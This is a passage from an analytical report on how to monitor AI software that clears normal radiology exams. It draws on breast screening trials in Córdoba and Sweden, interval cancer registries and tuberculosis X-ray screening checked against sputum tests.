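Besides mixed worklists, Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees teaching lists of normal exams, or having them write a second report on exams the AI called normal. The right proportion of normal images isn't obvious. Boutis and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners who practised on more normal images missed more fractures, and the best mix was 50% to 70% abnormal. They recommend more normal images for beginners, and fewer but harder normal images for people with more experience.

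Reviewing a sample of the X-rays that the software clears could give radiologists this practice, but whether it would be enough depends on how many the software clears. If cautious software clears half of 40,000 normal X-rays a year, radiologists still read the other 20,000, and reviewing 1,000 of the cleared ones adds only 5%. If it clears 95%, radiologists read only 2,000, and reviewing 1,000 more adds half again.

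Re-reading also teaches little unless the reviewer learns the right answer. The study of routine and occasional mammogram readers found that radiologists who got feedback on the women they had referred for further tests had higher specificity. A panel's verdicts would give reviewers similar feedback, but only on the exams they had flagged. Telling them which planted abnormalities they had missed would add feedback on exams they had not flagged.

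Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital with autonomous software could do this by choosing one day in 20 at random and having radiologists report every X-ray taken that day, while the software recorded its answers without showing them. If the software normally clears 20,000 exams a year, the chosen days would include about 1,000 exams that it would have cleared, the same number as in the audit. Radiologists wouldn't know which exams these were, and would see normal exams in their natural proportion. They would also find some of the disease the software missed before the patient received a wrong all-clear.

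Such days would also let radiologists practise for a software failure. Vara's plan for a breast screening site where the software fails is to return to full human reading, which protects patients only if the radiologists there can still do it. A scanner fault that began between two of these days, though, would go unnoticed for about three weeks on average, even if it were large enough to show up in a single day's exams. The Polish result is another reason for caution, since those doctors found the fewest adenomas on the days without AI.

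## The Córdoba breast screening trial, where radiologists also read what the AI cleared

The AITIC trial at a breast screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, worked much like these AI-free days, but with every exam from March 2022 to January 2024. Radiologists read all the participants' screening mammograms in the usual way, while software separately picked out the ones it would have cleared. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital led the trial, and her team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

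The group had already simulated the idea on 15,987 archived exams, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Novel research from Spain underlines potential of breast AI*. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) reports that the unit's radiologists also used the software as a daily aid from March 2021. The radiologists who read without AI in the trial had therefore had a year to get used to it. If this made them less attentive without it, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the trial would make the AI look somewhat better than it is.

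The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, who attend screening every two years. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which builds up thin slices of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The software was Transpara 1.7 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which gives each exam a score from 1 to 10. The team handled every exam in two ways:

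- Standard strategy: two radiologists read the exam independently, without AI.
- AI strategy: an exam scored 1 to 7 counted as normal and no human read it. Two radiologists read the exams scored 8 to 10, with help from the software.

Every woman also got the standard reading, so nobody depended on the software's all-clear. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) acknowledges that Transpara's European certificate doesn't cover clearing exams without a radiologist.

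OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind the headline results.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 (63.6% fewer) |
| Cancers detected | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

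Commentators disagree about the recall result. The team had decided in advance to call the AI strategy noninferior, meaning not appreciably worse, if the data ruled out a relative increase in recalls of more than 5%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%, so the whole interval was above the limit. The trial's abstract, reprinted in the French Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), therefore says that recall was "not noninferior". Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, report that it was noninferior, and Bahl also calls the increase statistically insignificant. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so roughly 190 more women had a false alarm.

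### Clearing exams and helping readers

The higher detection rate is weak evidence that clearing exams is safe, because the AI strategy made two changes. It took 19,917 exams away from the radiologists, which could only lower detection, and it helped them read the other 11,384, which produced all the gains.

| Who found the cancer | Number |
|---|---|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| Only the AI strategy | 54 |
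| Only the standard strategy, AI score 8 to 10 | 13 |
| Only the standard strategy, AI score 1 to 7 (cleared) | 11 |
| Total | 252 |

Among the exams that radiologists read with AI support, the AI strategy gained 54 cancers and lost 13, a net gain of 41. It lost another 11 among the low-scored exams that the AI cleared alone. If radiologists had read those exams too as part of the AI strategy, it would presumably have found 239 cancers instead of 228. This would have taken 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer, compared with about 320 readings per cancer in standard screening. A service that is short of radiologists might reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere.

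ScreenPoint Medical compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it, but the 11 include only cancers in exams the AI cleared. The whole AI strategy missed 24. The comparison also makes a benefit that came from helping radiologists read exams look like a benefit of clearing them.

Most of the 11 cancers were subtle, according to OncoDaily, but AI can also give low scores to exams with less subtle cancers. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on Norwegian exams that two radiologists had already read without AI. The 70% of exams with the lowest scores included 107 cancers that the radiologists had caught. In 12 of these, both radiologists had rated the breast at least 3 on a suspicion scale from 1 to 5.

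In Córdoba, nine of the 11 cancers that radiologists found in exams the AI had cleared came from tomosynthesis. Judging by the workload figures, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,770 ordinary mammograms. The radiologists therefore found about 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 cleared mammograms. The software may be worse at tomosynthesis, but radiologists are also better placed to notice its misses there because they generally find more cancers with tomosynthesis. With ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found about 28 more cancers than the standard strategy, which suggests that unaided radiologists were a weaker check on those exams.

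### What paired reading can show

Applying both strategies to the same women made the trial much better at detecting a difference between them. Suppose the team had instead applied each strategy to a separate group of 31,301 women and found the same 198 and 228 cancers. The difference between the counts would vary by chance by about 21 ($\sqrt{198+228}$), so a difference of 30 would have been unconvincing. In the paired trial, the difference depends only on the 78 cancers that just one strategy found, not the 174 that both found, so it varies by chance by only about 9 ($\sqrt{78}$).

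Paired reading is also a good reference standard for cleared exams. It covered all of them, and the radiologists who read them without AI could not be influenced by the software's all-clear. The cleared exams were mixed in with the rest, so readers saw cancers at the usual screening rate. If a radiologist suspected cancer, further tests could confirm or rule it out without waiting for symptoms.

The AI is known to have missed 11 cancers in the 19,917 exams it cleared, a rate of 0.055%, or about a fifth of the 0.3% assumed earlier for chest X-rays. A random sample of 1,000 of these exams would have contained about half a known missed cancer on average. In the chest X-ray example, reviewers needed a sample large enough to expect nine misses to have a 79% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled. Here, they would need about 16,000 exams to expect nine misses.

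The comparison also shows that reading by two radiologists missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found. Not all of them were equally important. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never would. Given the totals, that is about 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more in situ. A biopsy can establish that a radiologist missed a cancer, but not that the miss would have harmed the woman.

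Even a panel can overlook such cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a British study in which software checked mammograms in the Aberdeen area alongside routine double reading. Other readers looked again at 1,345 exams for which the software had suggested a recall and the radiologists had not. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. In four of the 11 cases, arbiters had already discussed the exam in the routine process and decided against a recall.

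### Cancers that both overlooked

Women in Córdoba had no further tests if both strategies cleared them, so there may have been more cancers than the 252 found. This is verification bias again, though milder, because a positive result from either strategy led to tests.

Interval cancers would reveal some of the cancers that both strategies missed, but MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* doesn't list them among the trial's registered outcomes. Another copy of the registry entry, from Syfrah (2021), gives the day the last woman was screened as the end of the study. OncoDaily says that the paired design can't assess interval cancers. It can't use them to compare the two strategies, because both missed every one, but the team could still count how many occurred among the women whose exams the software would have cleared. The last of these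 women were due for their next screening in January 2026, so a cancer registry should by now have most of the data for that count.

Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of the number. In the study by Hovda and colleagues, the lowest-scored 70% of exams (about 712,000) were followed by 625 interval cancers within two years, or 0.88 per 1,000. So for every cancer that radiologists caught in this group, nearly six appeared later. In a smaller Norwegian study that used a newer version of Transpara on tomosynthesis, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 46 interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7. The software scored 30,724 exams in that screening round. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that triage could remove about 70%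 of these exams from human reading. If those were the exams scored 1 to 7, the rate is again about 0.88 per 1,000.

At this rate, Córdoba's 19,917 cleared exams would be followed by about 18 interval cancers, besides the 11 that the radiologists caught. Few of the 18 would be clear misses. When three radiologists in the study by Moshina and colleagues reviewed the 19 low-scored exams, knowing where each cancer was, they found nothing that warranted a recall in 12, faint or non-specific signs in six, and an obvious miss in only one.

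Interval cancers don't include slow-growing cancers that both strategies missed and that the next screening picks up. There is a hint that Córdoba had some of these. ScreenPoint Medical says that 91% of the cancers the AI missed had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, which fits ten of the 11 in cleared exams. If those ten were evenly split, each reader caught six of the 11, and the other reader caught only one of those six. By the reasoning of the McGill cervical smear laboratory, each reader was then catching about a sixth of the cancers present. That would make 36 in total, of which both readers and the software missed 25.

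That estimate depends on a single cancer that both readers caught. If they had caught two of the same cancers, the estimated number that everyone missed would fall from 25 to about ten. But two readers who rarely catch the same cancers have probably both missed others.

### Repeating the comparison from time to time

A programme that has started autonomous reading could return to full double reading for a while, with the software recording its answers in the background. A study by de Vries and colleagues shows how this might work. For about seven months in 2023, their software analysed mammograms during routine screening, and readers saw its opinion only after making their own decision. The team also used the data to simulate 17 ways of using the software, with four different operating points. A periodic comparison could therefore help a programme choose a better threshold as well as check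 the current one.

Suppose a unit of Córdoba's size screens 17,000 women a year and the software clears 10,900 of them. At the trial's rate, radiologists would find about six cancers a year if they read all the cleared exams. If they did this reading one year in every five, the unit's average saving in workload would fall from 64% to 51%. The unit might decide to investigate if radiologists found 11 or more cancers in one of those years, which would happen by chance 4% of the time if the software's miss rate had not changed. If the miss rate had doubled, they would have a 65% chance of finding that many.

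Reading a random fifth of the cleared exams every year would, over five years, take as much work as the periodic comparison and produce as much evidence. The periodic comparison collects that evidence in one year but leaves the unit unprotected for the other four. If the software suddenly began to clear a third of all the unit's cancers, about 36 a year, the continuous sample would contain about seven of them within a year, when it usually contains one. Continuous sampling is clearly better for detecting a sudden, large failure, but neither method detects a small loss of accuracy quickly.

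A national programme could get some of the benefits of both by having a different fifth of its units run the full comparison each year. Some units would then always be checking the software, and a fault that affected every unit would show up in the pooled results. A fault at a single unit could still go unnoticed until that unit's turn came.

It may also be worth starting a new comparison whenever the software or scanners change, even if none is scheduled. De Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the mammography machines during their study because earlier work had shown that such changes might affect the software. Even so, the software would have recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a machine update before the study began. The vendor had advised recalibration, but there wasn't time. A comparison measures the software and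 scanners as they were during the study. Córdoba's results are for version 1.7 of Transpara, and the Norwegian tomosynthesis study already used version 2.1.

Results from one programme may not apply to another either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for the software working alone, but a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. (The AUC is the probability that the software scores a random exam with cancer higher than a random one without.) The review concludes that each programme has to validate the software locally, and that there was not yet evidence for replacing radiologists with autonomous AI. It predates the Córdoba results, but one trial at one hospital doesn't remove the need for local checks.

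The radiologists in the comparison may change too. GEMINI's radiologists found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in routine reading, compared with 8.0 in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues think taking part in a study may have made the radiologists read better, though they also mention delays to screening during the pandemic. After four years of autonomous reading, radiologists might instead be out of practice, so the unit would need to plant some known cancers in each comparison to tell a change in the software from a change in the readers.

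## The Swedish MASAI trial and cancers found between screenings

Most of the checks described so far require someone to reread images, so they depend on how well that person still reads them. In breast screening, interval cancers, which are found between screenings, provide another source of evidence. Most are found through a lump and a biopsy, so a programme that counts them learns something about its misses even if its radiologists are out of practice. The largest demonstration is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

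### Two groups of 53,000 women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden joined the trial. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the exam to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7, the version used in Córdoba, scored each exam. One radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious spots on exams scored 8 or higher. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read, according to the trial's 2023 safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

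So at least one radiologist read every exam in both groups. MASAI is good evidence that outcomes can be used to judge a new way of reading mammograms, but it did not test AI reading them alone. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, said in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

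The table's interval cancer figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and its workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
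| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 (44.2% fewer) |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| 95% confidence interval, per 1,000 | 1.42 to 2.15 | 1.23 to 1.92 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

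The team had planned to accept the AI strategy if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the strategy passed narrowly. Much of the coverage, including ecancer's, described the result as a 12% reduction. A Barcelona breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called that reduction clinically relevant. But the difference was 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

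The trial was also barely large enough. If both groups had had 88 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34, and the AI strategy would have failed the test despite matching double reading.

Outcome data can also show how serious the missed cancers were. In MASAI this information came from pathology, whereas the Danish chest X-ray study relied on one radiologist's grading. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89), including fewer that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues didn't test the differences formally, but none of them suggests that the AI strategy missed more dangerous cancers.

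MASAI allows a rough guess at what autonomous reading would have done. Among the first 80,000 women, the software gave 30,464 exams in the AI group a score of 1 to 7. Radiologists read each of these exams once and found six cancers, or 0.2 per 1,000, about the same rate as among the ordinary mammograms that the software cleared in Córdoba. That rate implies about eight such cancers in the full trial. If nobody had read these exams and all eight had turned up later as interval cancers, the AI group would have had about 90 interval cancers, still fewer than the control group's 93. Radiologists would have avoided another 40,000 or so readings.

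The guess leaves out that the radiologists also recalled women who had reported a symptom such as a lump. These women made up 114 of the 440 recalls among exams scored 1 to 9, and a programme with autonomous reading would need another way to identify them.

### How a programme finds out about a cancer it missed

Every Swedish resident has a personal identity number, which appears in both the screening programme's list of exams and the regional cancer registry's list of diagnoses. Matching the two lists shows which women were diagnosed with cancer after a normal exam. Reports reach the registry with some delay, so for their early safety analysis Lång and colleagues also reviewed the patient records of every woman the radiologists had recalled. They confirmed each cancer from a pathologist's report on a biopsy or surgically removed tissue.

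None of this depends on a routine radiologist's opinion of the mammogram. The woman notices a lump, her doctor sends her for tests, and the pathologist looks at cells. They don't need to know what the software decided, and they can't copy its mistakes. The match also covers every exam, including those the software cleared. A cancer registry therefore does better than any human reader on coverage, correctness and independence. However, a recent all-clear may make a woman or her doctor slower to investigate a lump, which could delay the diagnosis past the two-year limit.

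This matching depends on accurate lists of interval cancers. The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local databases can lack some interval cancers, and its team had to add cases until each screening service matched the rate in the national system. A hospital that relied on an incomplete local list would think its software safer than it was. Lists can also include too many cases. The Norwegian tomosynthesis study by Moshina and colleagues started with 49 registered interval cancers, but one had been found at screening. The team also excluded two found by accident in tissue from breast reductions.

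Comparing interval cancer rates between programmes can mislead. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, found published rates from 0.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 exams. Some programmes count only invasive cancers, some screen every three years and others every one or two, and breast cancer is more common in some populations. Even within Norway's national programme, Hovda and colleagues found rates from 1.3 to 2.1 per 1,000 across ten centres. So a unit that introduces autonomous reading should compare its interval cancer rate with its own earlier rate.

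### Missed, hard to see or not there yet

Most interval cancers do not result from reading errors. Some grow from nothing visible to a lump within months, and others are hidden by dense breast tissue. To tell these from missed cancers, experts re-examine the screening mammogram for signs of the cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for southern Sweden in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, and *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* gives typical English figures.

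| Review | Interval cancers | No sign at screening | Subtle signs | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Sweden | 429 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | 46 | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| England | typical 100 | 80% | 13% | 7% |

Reviewers judged that 12.9% of interval cancers had been missed in a British group of women described in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, and 31% in the Swiss review by Subelack and colleagues, which had no separate category for subtle signs. The shares differ partly because the reviewers worked differently. In a pilot study cited by Houssami and Hunter, reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers found suspicious signs more often than reviewers who read the same mammograms in routine work. Lång and Hofvind's reviewers looked at the screening exam before the later exam that showed the cancer. This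 reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because they knew that every woman in the series had cancer.

The consequences of a verdict may also influence reviewers. Under the English pathway in *Breast screening*, staff confirm the diagnosis and collect the pathology reports before they review the screening images. If they judge the original reading unsatisfactory, the service has a formal duty to tell the woman, so local reviewers have a reason to classify doubtful cases as "hard to see". The English guidance acknowledges that screening units classify interval cancers differently.

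Human readers therefore return at this stage, but they have far less to review. MASAI had 175 interval cancers to review, compared with 61,248 readings in its AI group alone. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team was working on this review.

### Cancers that don't surface in time

A registry can record a cancer only after somebody has diagnosed it, and MASAI shows how many cancers a registry can miss as a result. During screening and the following two years, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. A computer had assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. More likely, some women in the control group still had an undiagnosed cancer after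 two years.

This makes double reading look better than it was. If the control group really had about 420 cancers, its radiologists found 63% of them, not 73.8%. The AI group's 80.5% is probably too high for the same reason.

Some of the undiscovered cancers will appear at the next screening, and others might never cause harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers and the control group had 45, which raises the possibility of overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of this increase was high-grade disease and that the lowest grade hadn't increased, so harmless findings probably explain only part of the gap.

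The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found, though with such small numbers the true ratio could be anywhere from none to about one in two. This is worrying for a programme that wants to check autonomous software. If faulty software cleared 76 cancers that radiologists would have caught, the registry might show only about a dozen extra interval cancers in the next two years. The rest would not be found until the next screening, by which time they would have grown. A programme should therefore also count the cancers that its next screening round finds in women whose previous exam the software cleared. Lång's team plans to study the next round in MASAI.

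### A rise from 1.6 to 2.0 per 1,000

Suppose a programme knows from its records that it has 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 exams, and that after it starts autonomous reading the rate rises to 2.0. It wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one, the number of exams it needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

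where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. With $p_0 = 0.0016$ and $p_1 = 0.0020$, this gives about 67,000 exams. At the old rate the programme would expect 107 interval cancers among them, and it would investigate if it counted 125 or more. At the new rate it would expect 134.

Copenhagen's regional programme could collect that many exams in about 11 months. A unit that screens 17,000 women a year, like Córdoba's, would need four years. Either programme then has to wait two years after the last exam, and perhaps up to another year for the registry to receive nearly all the diagnoses. Copenhagen would have its answer almost four years after the change, and the smaller unit after about seven. Meanwhile, the fault would add 28 interval cancers a year in a programme of Copenhagen's size.

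Data on interval cancers take years to arrive in routine screening too. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported their interval cancers in January 2026. In Copenhagen, software has been the first reader of low-risk mammograms since November 2021, with a radiologist as the second reader. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) still listed data on interval cancers as the next step in February 2026. By then Copenhagen had replaced version 1.7 of the software, Transpara, with version 2.1, so the results for the first years will apply to software it no longer uses.

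Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that they can run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This would partly solve the problem of outdated results, because it could reveal a bad update before any woman is affected. But, as with the stored X-rays discussed earlier, it could not reveal a problem caused by a new scanner.

A programme can also make a fault easier to detect in the same exams by counting cancers more selectively. At the Norwegian rate used for Córdoba, 0.88 interval cancers follow every 1,000 cleared exams. If a fault in autonomous reading adds 0.4 interval cancers per 1,000 exams overall, all of the extra cancers follow cleared exams, so the increase is easier to see in that group. It is easier still to see if the programme counts only the cancers that experts judge to have been missed, about a fifth of the total.

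| What the programme counts | Usual rate per 1,000 | Rate after the fault | Exams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interval cancers | 1.6 | 2.0 | 67,000 |
| Interval cancers after cleared exams | 0.88 | 1.45 | 29,000, of which 20,000 cleared |
| Interval cancers that experts judge missed | 0.32 | 0.72 | 17,000 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the experts would recognise every additional cancer as a miss. The Norwegian panel's verdicts on low-scored exams suggest that the experts would classify many as "subtle signs" or "no sign", so the count of misses would rise much less. The row also assumes that the experts judge as strictly after the change as before it. Counting the interval cancers after cleared exams avoids both problems and needs no radiologist, only a record of which exams the software cleared.

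Counting only first-year interval cancers would shorten the wait, and those cancers are more likely to have been missed at screening. In a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter summarise, experts judged that 31% of those from the first year had been missed, against 19% of those from the second. But most interval cancers appear in the second year. Based on the Dutch shares and Irish data in which 30% appeared in the first year, the programme would need about 120,000 exams instead of 67,000. Even Copenhagen would save only a few months.

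These calculations all assume a modest fault. A severe one would raise the count sooner, but no faster than cancers grow and women notice them. A programme therefore could not rely on its registry alone to protect women in the first year or two.

### Imaging without such a registry

The same method works for other cancer screening. One lung screening trial scanned 7,155 people with CT and then checked a national cancer registry for another two years. It found 34 people with interval cancers and 187 whose cancers the scans had caught, a sensitivity of 84.6%, according to The ASCO Post. A hospital that clears chest X-rays could likewise match them with later lung cancers.

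No such registry exists for most other findings on chest X-rays, most fractures on limb X-rays, or most small bleeds and clots on emergency CT scans. Registries built from radiologists' reports, such as Assess-AI, store what a radiologist thought of the image, not what later happened to the patient. Denmark comes closest to a general solution because it records the diagnoses from every hospital visit under the patient's identity number. These records would show that a cleared patient came back to hospital with pneumonia, but would miss one who recovered at home.

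Even a complete record would be harder to interpret for acute disease. A breast tumour that is 2 cm wide three months after a mammogram was almost certainly there on the day of the exam, whether or not anyone could have seen it. But pneumonia can develop in days, and a patient can break a wrist soon after leaving the hospital. A diagnosis a week after an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the software missed something, and somebody would have to look at the X-ray to find out.

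## Tuberculosis screening checked by laboratory tests

Tuberculosis is an exception among the diseases that show on a chest X-ray, because a laboratory can look for the bacteria in sputum (mucus from the lungs) collected on the day of the exam. This makes it possible to check the software's reading without waiting for a registry or having someone judge the image again. Tuberculosis is also the disease for which the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software as a replacement for human readers. Under WHO (2021), software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO advises tuberculosis screening. The recommendation also covers triage, or deciding which patients with symptoms or risk factors need further tests.

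The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence for it as low-certainty. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, an expert group reviewed three products without knowing their brand names. The group compared each product's specificity, at a threshold that caught 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies. The ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference. The recommendation applies only to tuberculosis in the lungs, to digital images taken from the front or back, and to software that performs no worse than the three products did.

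WHO kept the wording in a 2025 guideline. In June 2025 it also approved six products after an independent evaluation by the Geneva foundation FIND, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

### From score to sputum test

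The software scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, depending on the product. The programme chooses a threshold, and staff ask everyone who scores above it for a sputum sample. Labs usually test the sample with Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA within hours. People below the threshold get no sputum test, so their X-rays count as cleared of tuberculosis.

The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) describes a programme of this kind in Delhi's slums. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 168,568 residents had an X-ray, and software from the Indian company Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them. Of these, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877. The programme did not offer sputum tests to the 150,191 residents who were not flagged.

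### Everyone tested in Dhaka

To find out how many cases such software misses, researchers have to test people whatever their X-ray shows. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, did this with 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Almost all had symptoms. Everyone had an X-ray and an Xpert test, which was positive in 3,675 people (15.3%).

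Three radiologists took turns reading the X-rays, knowing only the patient's age and sex. They classed each X-ray as highly suggestive of tuberculosis, possibly tuberculosis, abnormal but not tuberculosis, or normal. Five commercial programs, whose makers had no part in designing or analysing the study, later scored the same images. The team set each program's threshold so that it caught the same share of cases as the radiologists, then compared specificity.

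| What counts as a positive reading by the radiologist | Cases caught | Radiologists' specificity | Specificity of the five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly suggestive | 38.9% | 88.9% | 93.5–98.0% |
| Highly suggestive or possible | 88.5% | 62.5% | 64.1–76.7% |
| Any abnormality | 95.0% | 45.7% | 47.5–63.5% |

All five programs did better than the radiologists at each level, though the weakest did only slightly better. In the middle row, the best program would have spared about 2,900 people without tuberculosis a sputum test while finding as many cases.

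This counts heavily against the strong claim that human review is the only dependable reference. The radiologists thought that 10,837 of the X-rays showed definite or possible tuberculosis, but only 3,254 of those people had a positive sputum test. A perfect program would flag exactly the people with a positive test, but an auditor who used the radiologists' readings as ground truth would conclude that it had missed 7,583 of 10,837 cases, a sensitivity of 30%.

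A defender of human review could fairly reply that "possibly tuberculosis" is a loose category and that a panel would have done better than one reader. Old scars can also look like active disease, but those scars are difficult for a panel too, and the laboratory test avoids the problem because it doesn't use the image.

### Later studies, with stricter tests

Qin and colleagues couldn't afford sputum culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria over several weeks. Culture finds some cases that Xpert misses. Studies that used culture have broadly confirmed the software's accuracy in clinics. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review of the field, describes a study of 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, in which two programs each had a sensitivity of 93%, with specificities of 75% and 69%. In another study, of 1,392 adults in Lesotho and South Africa, CAD4TB, a Dutch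 program that was also one of the five in Dhaka, had a specificity of 68% at a sensitivity of 90%. Staff asked everyone in that study for two sputum samples, whatever their X-ray showed, according to *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*.

Results are worse when programmes screen whole communities, where many people with tuberculosis don't feel ill. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, pooled five South African studies and compared 501 people who tested positive on Xpert or culture with 938 who tested negative on both. More than half of the cases had no symptoms. To catch 90% of the cases, CAD4TB had to flag more than half of the people who tested negative.

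When expert human readers counted only features of active tuberculosis, they caught 70.7% of the cases with a specificity of 63.5%. At one threshold, the software did better on both measures, with 76.2% and 70.6%. Experts read X-rays better than ordinary readers do, and WHO notes that in many places the reader is a general practitioner without radiology training.

A sputum test only checks for tuberculosis, though. The Dhaka radiologists marked 3,625 X-rays, about one in seven, as abnormal but not tuberculosis. WHO lists tuberculosis software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback, and a negative sputum test doesn't rule them out. To find out how many people with lung tumours it had sent home, a programme would still need human readers and cancer registries.

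### Cases below the threshold

In routine use, only people who score above the threshold get the sputum test, so the programme faces the verification bias described at the start. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) offered X-rays to anyone aged 15 or over at health centres, markets and transport hubs in Uganda, and screened 52,835 people with Qure.ai's qXR. For most of the study they used an unusually low threshold of 0.1 (the manufacturer recommends 0.5). Even so, 43,886 people (83%) scored below 0.1, and nobody asked them for sputum.

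The software's sensitivity therefore depends on a guess about how many of these people would have tested positive. If 0.1% would have, which the team considered the best estimate, the software catches 79.1% of all cases at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. If the share was 0.3%, Uganda's national average, it catches only 65.6%. The difference comes from roughly 90 undiagnosed people among nearly 44,000.

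Applying the same two guesses to Delhi's 150,191 unflagged residents gives between 150 and 450 missed cases, in addition to the 877 that the programme found. The programme's sensitivity would then be between 66% and 85%, and its own data cannot narrow that range.

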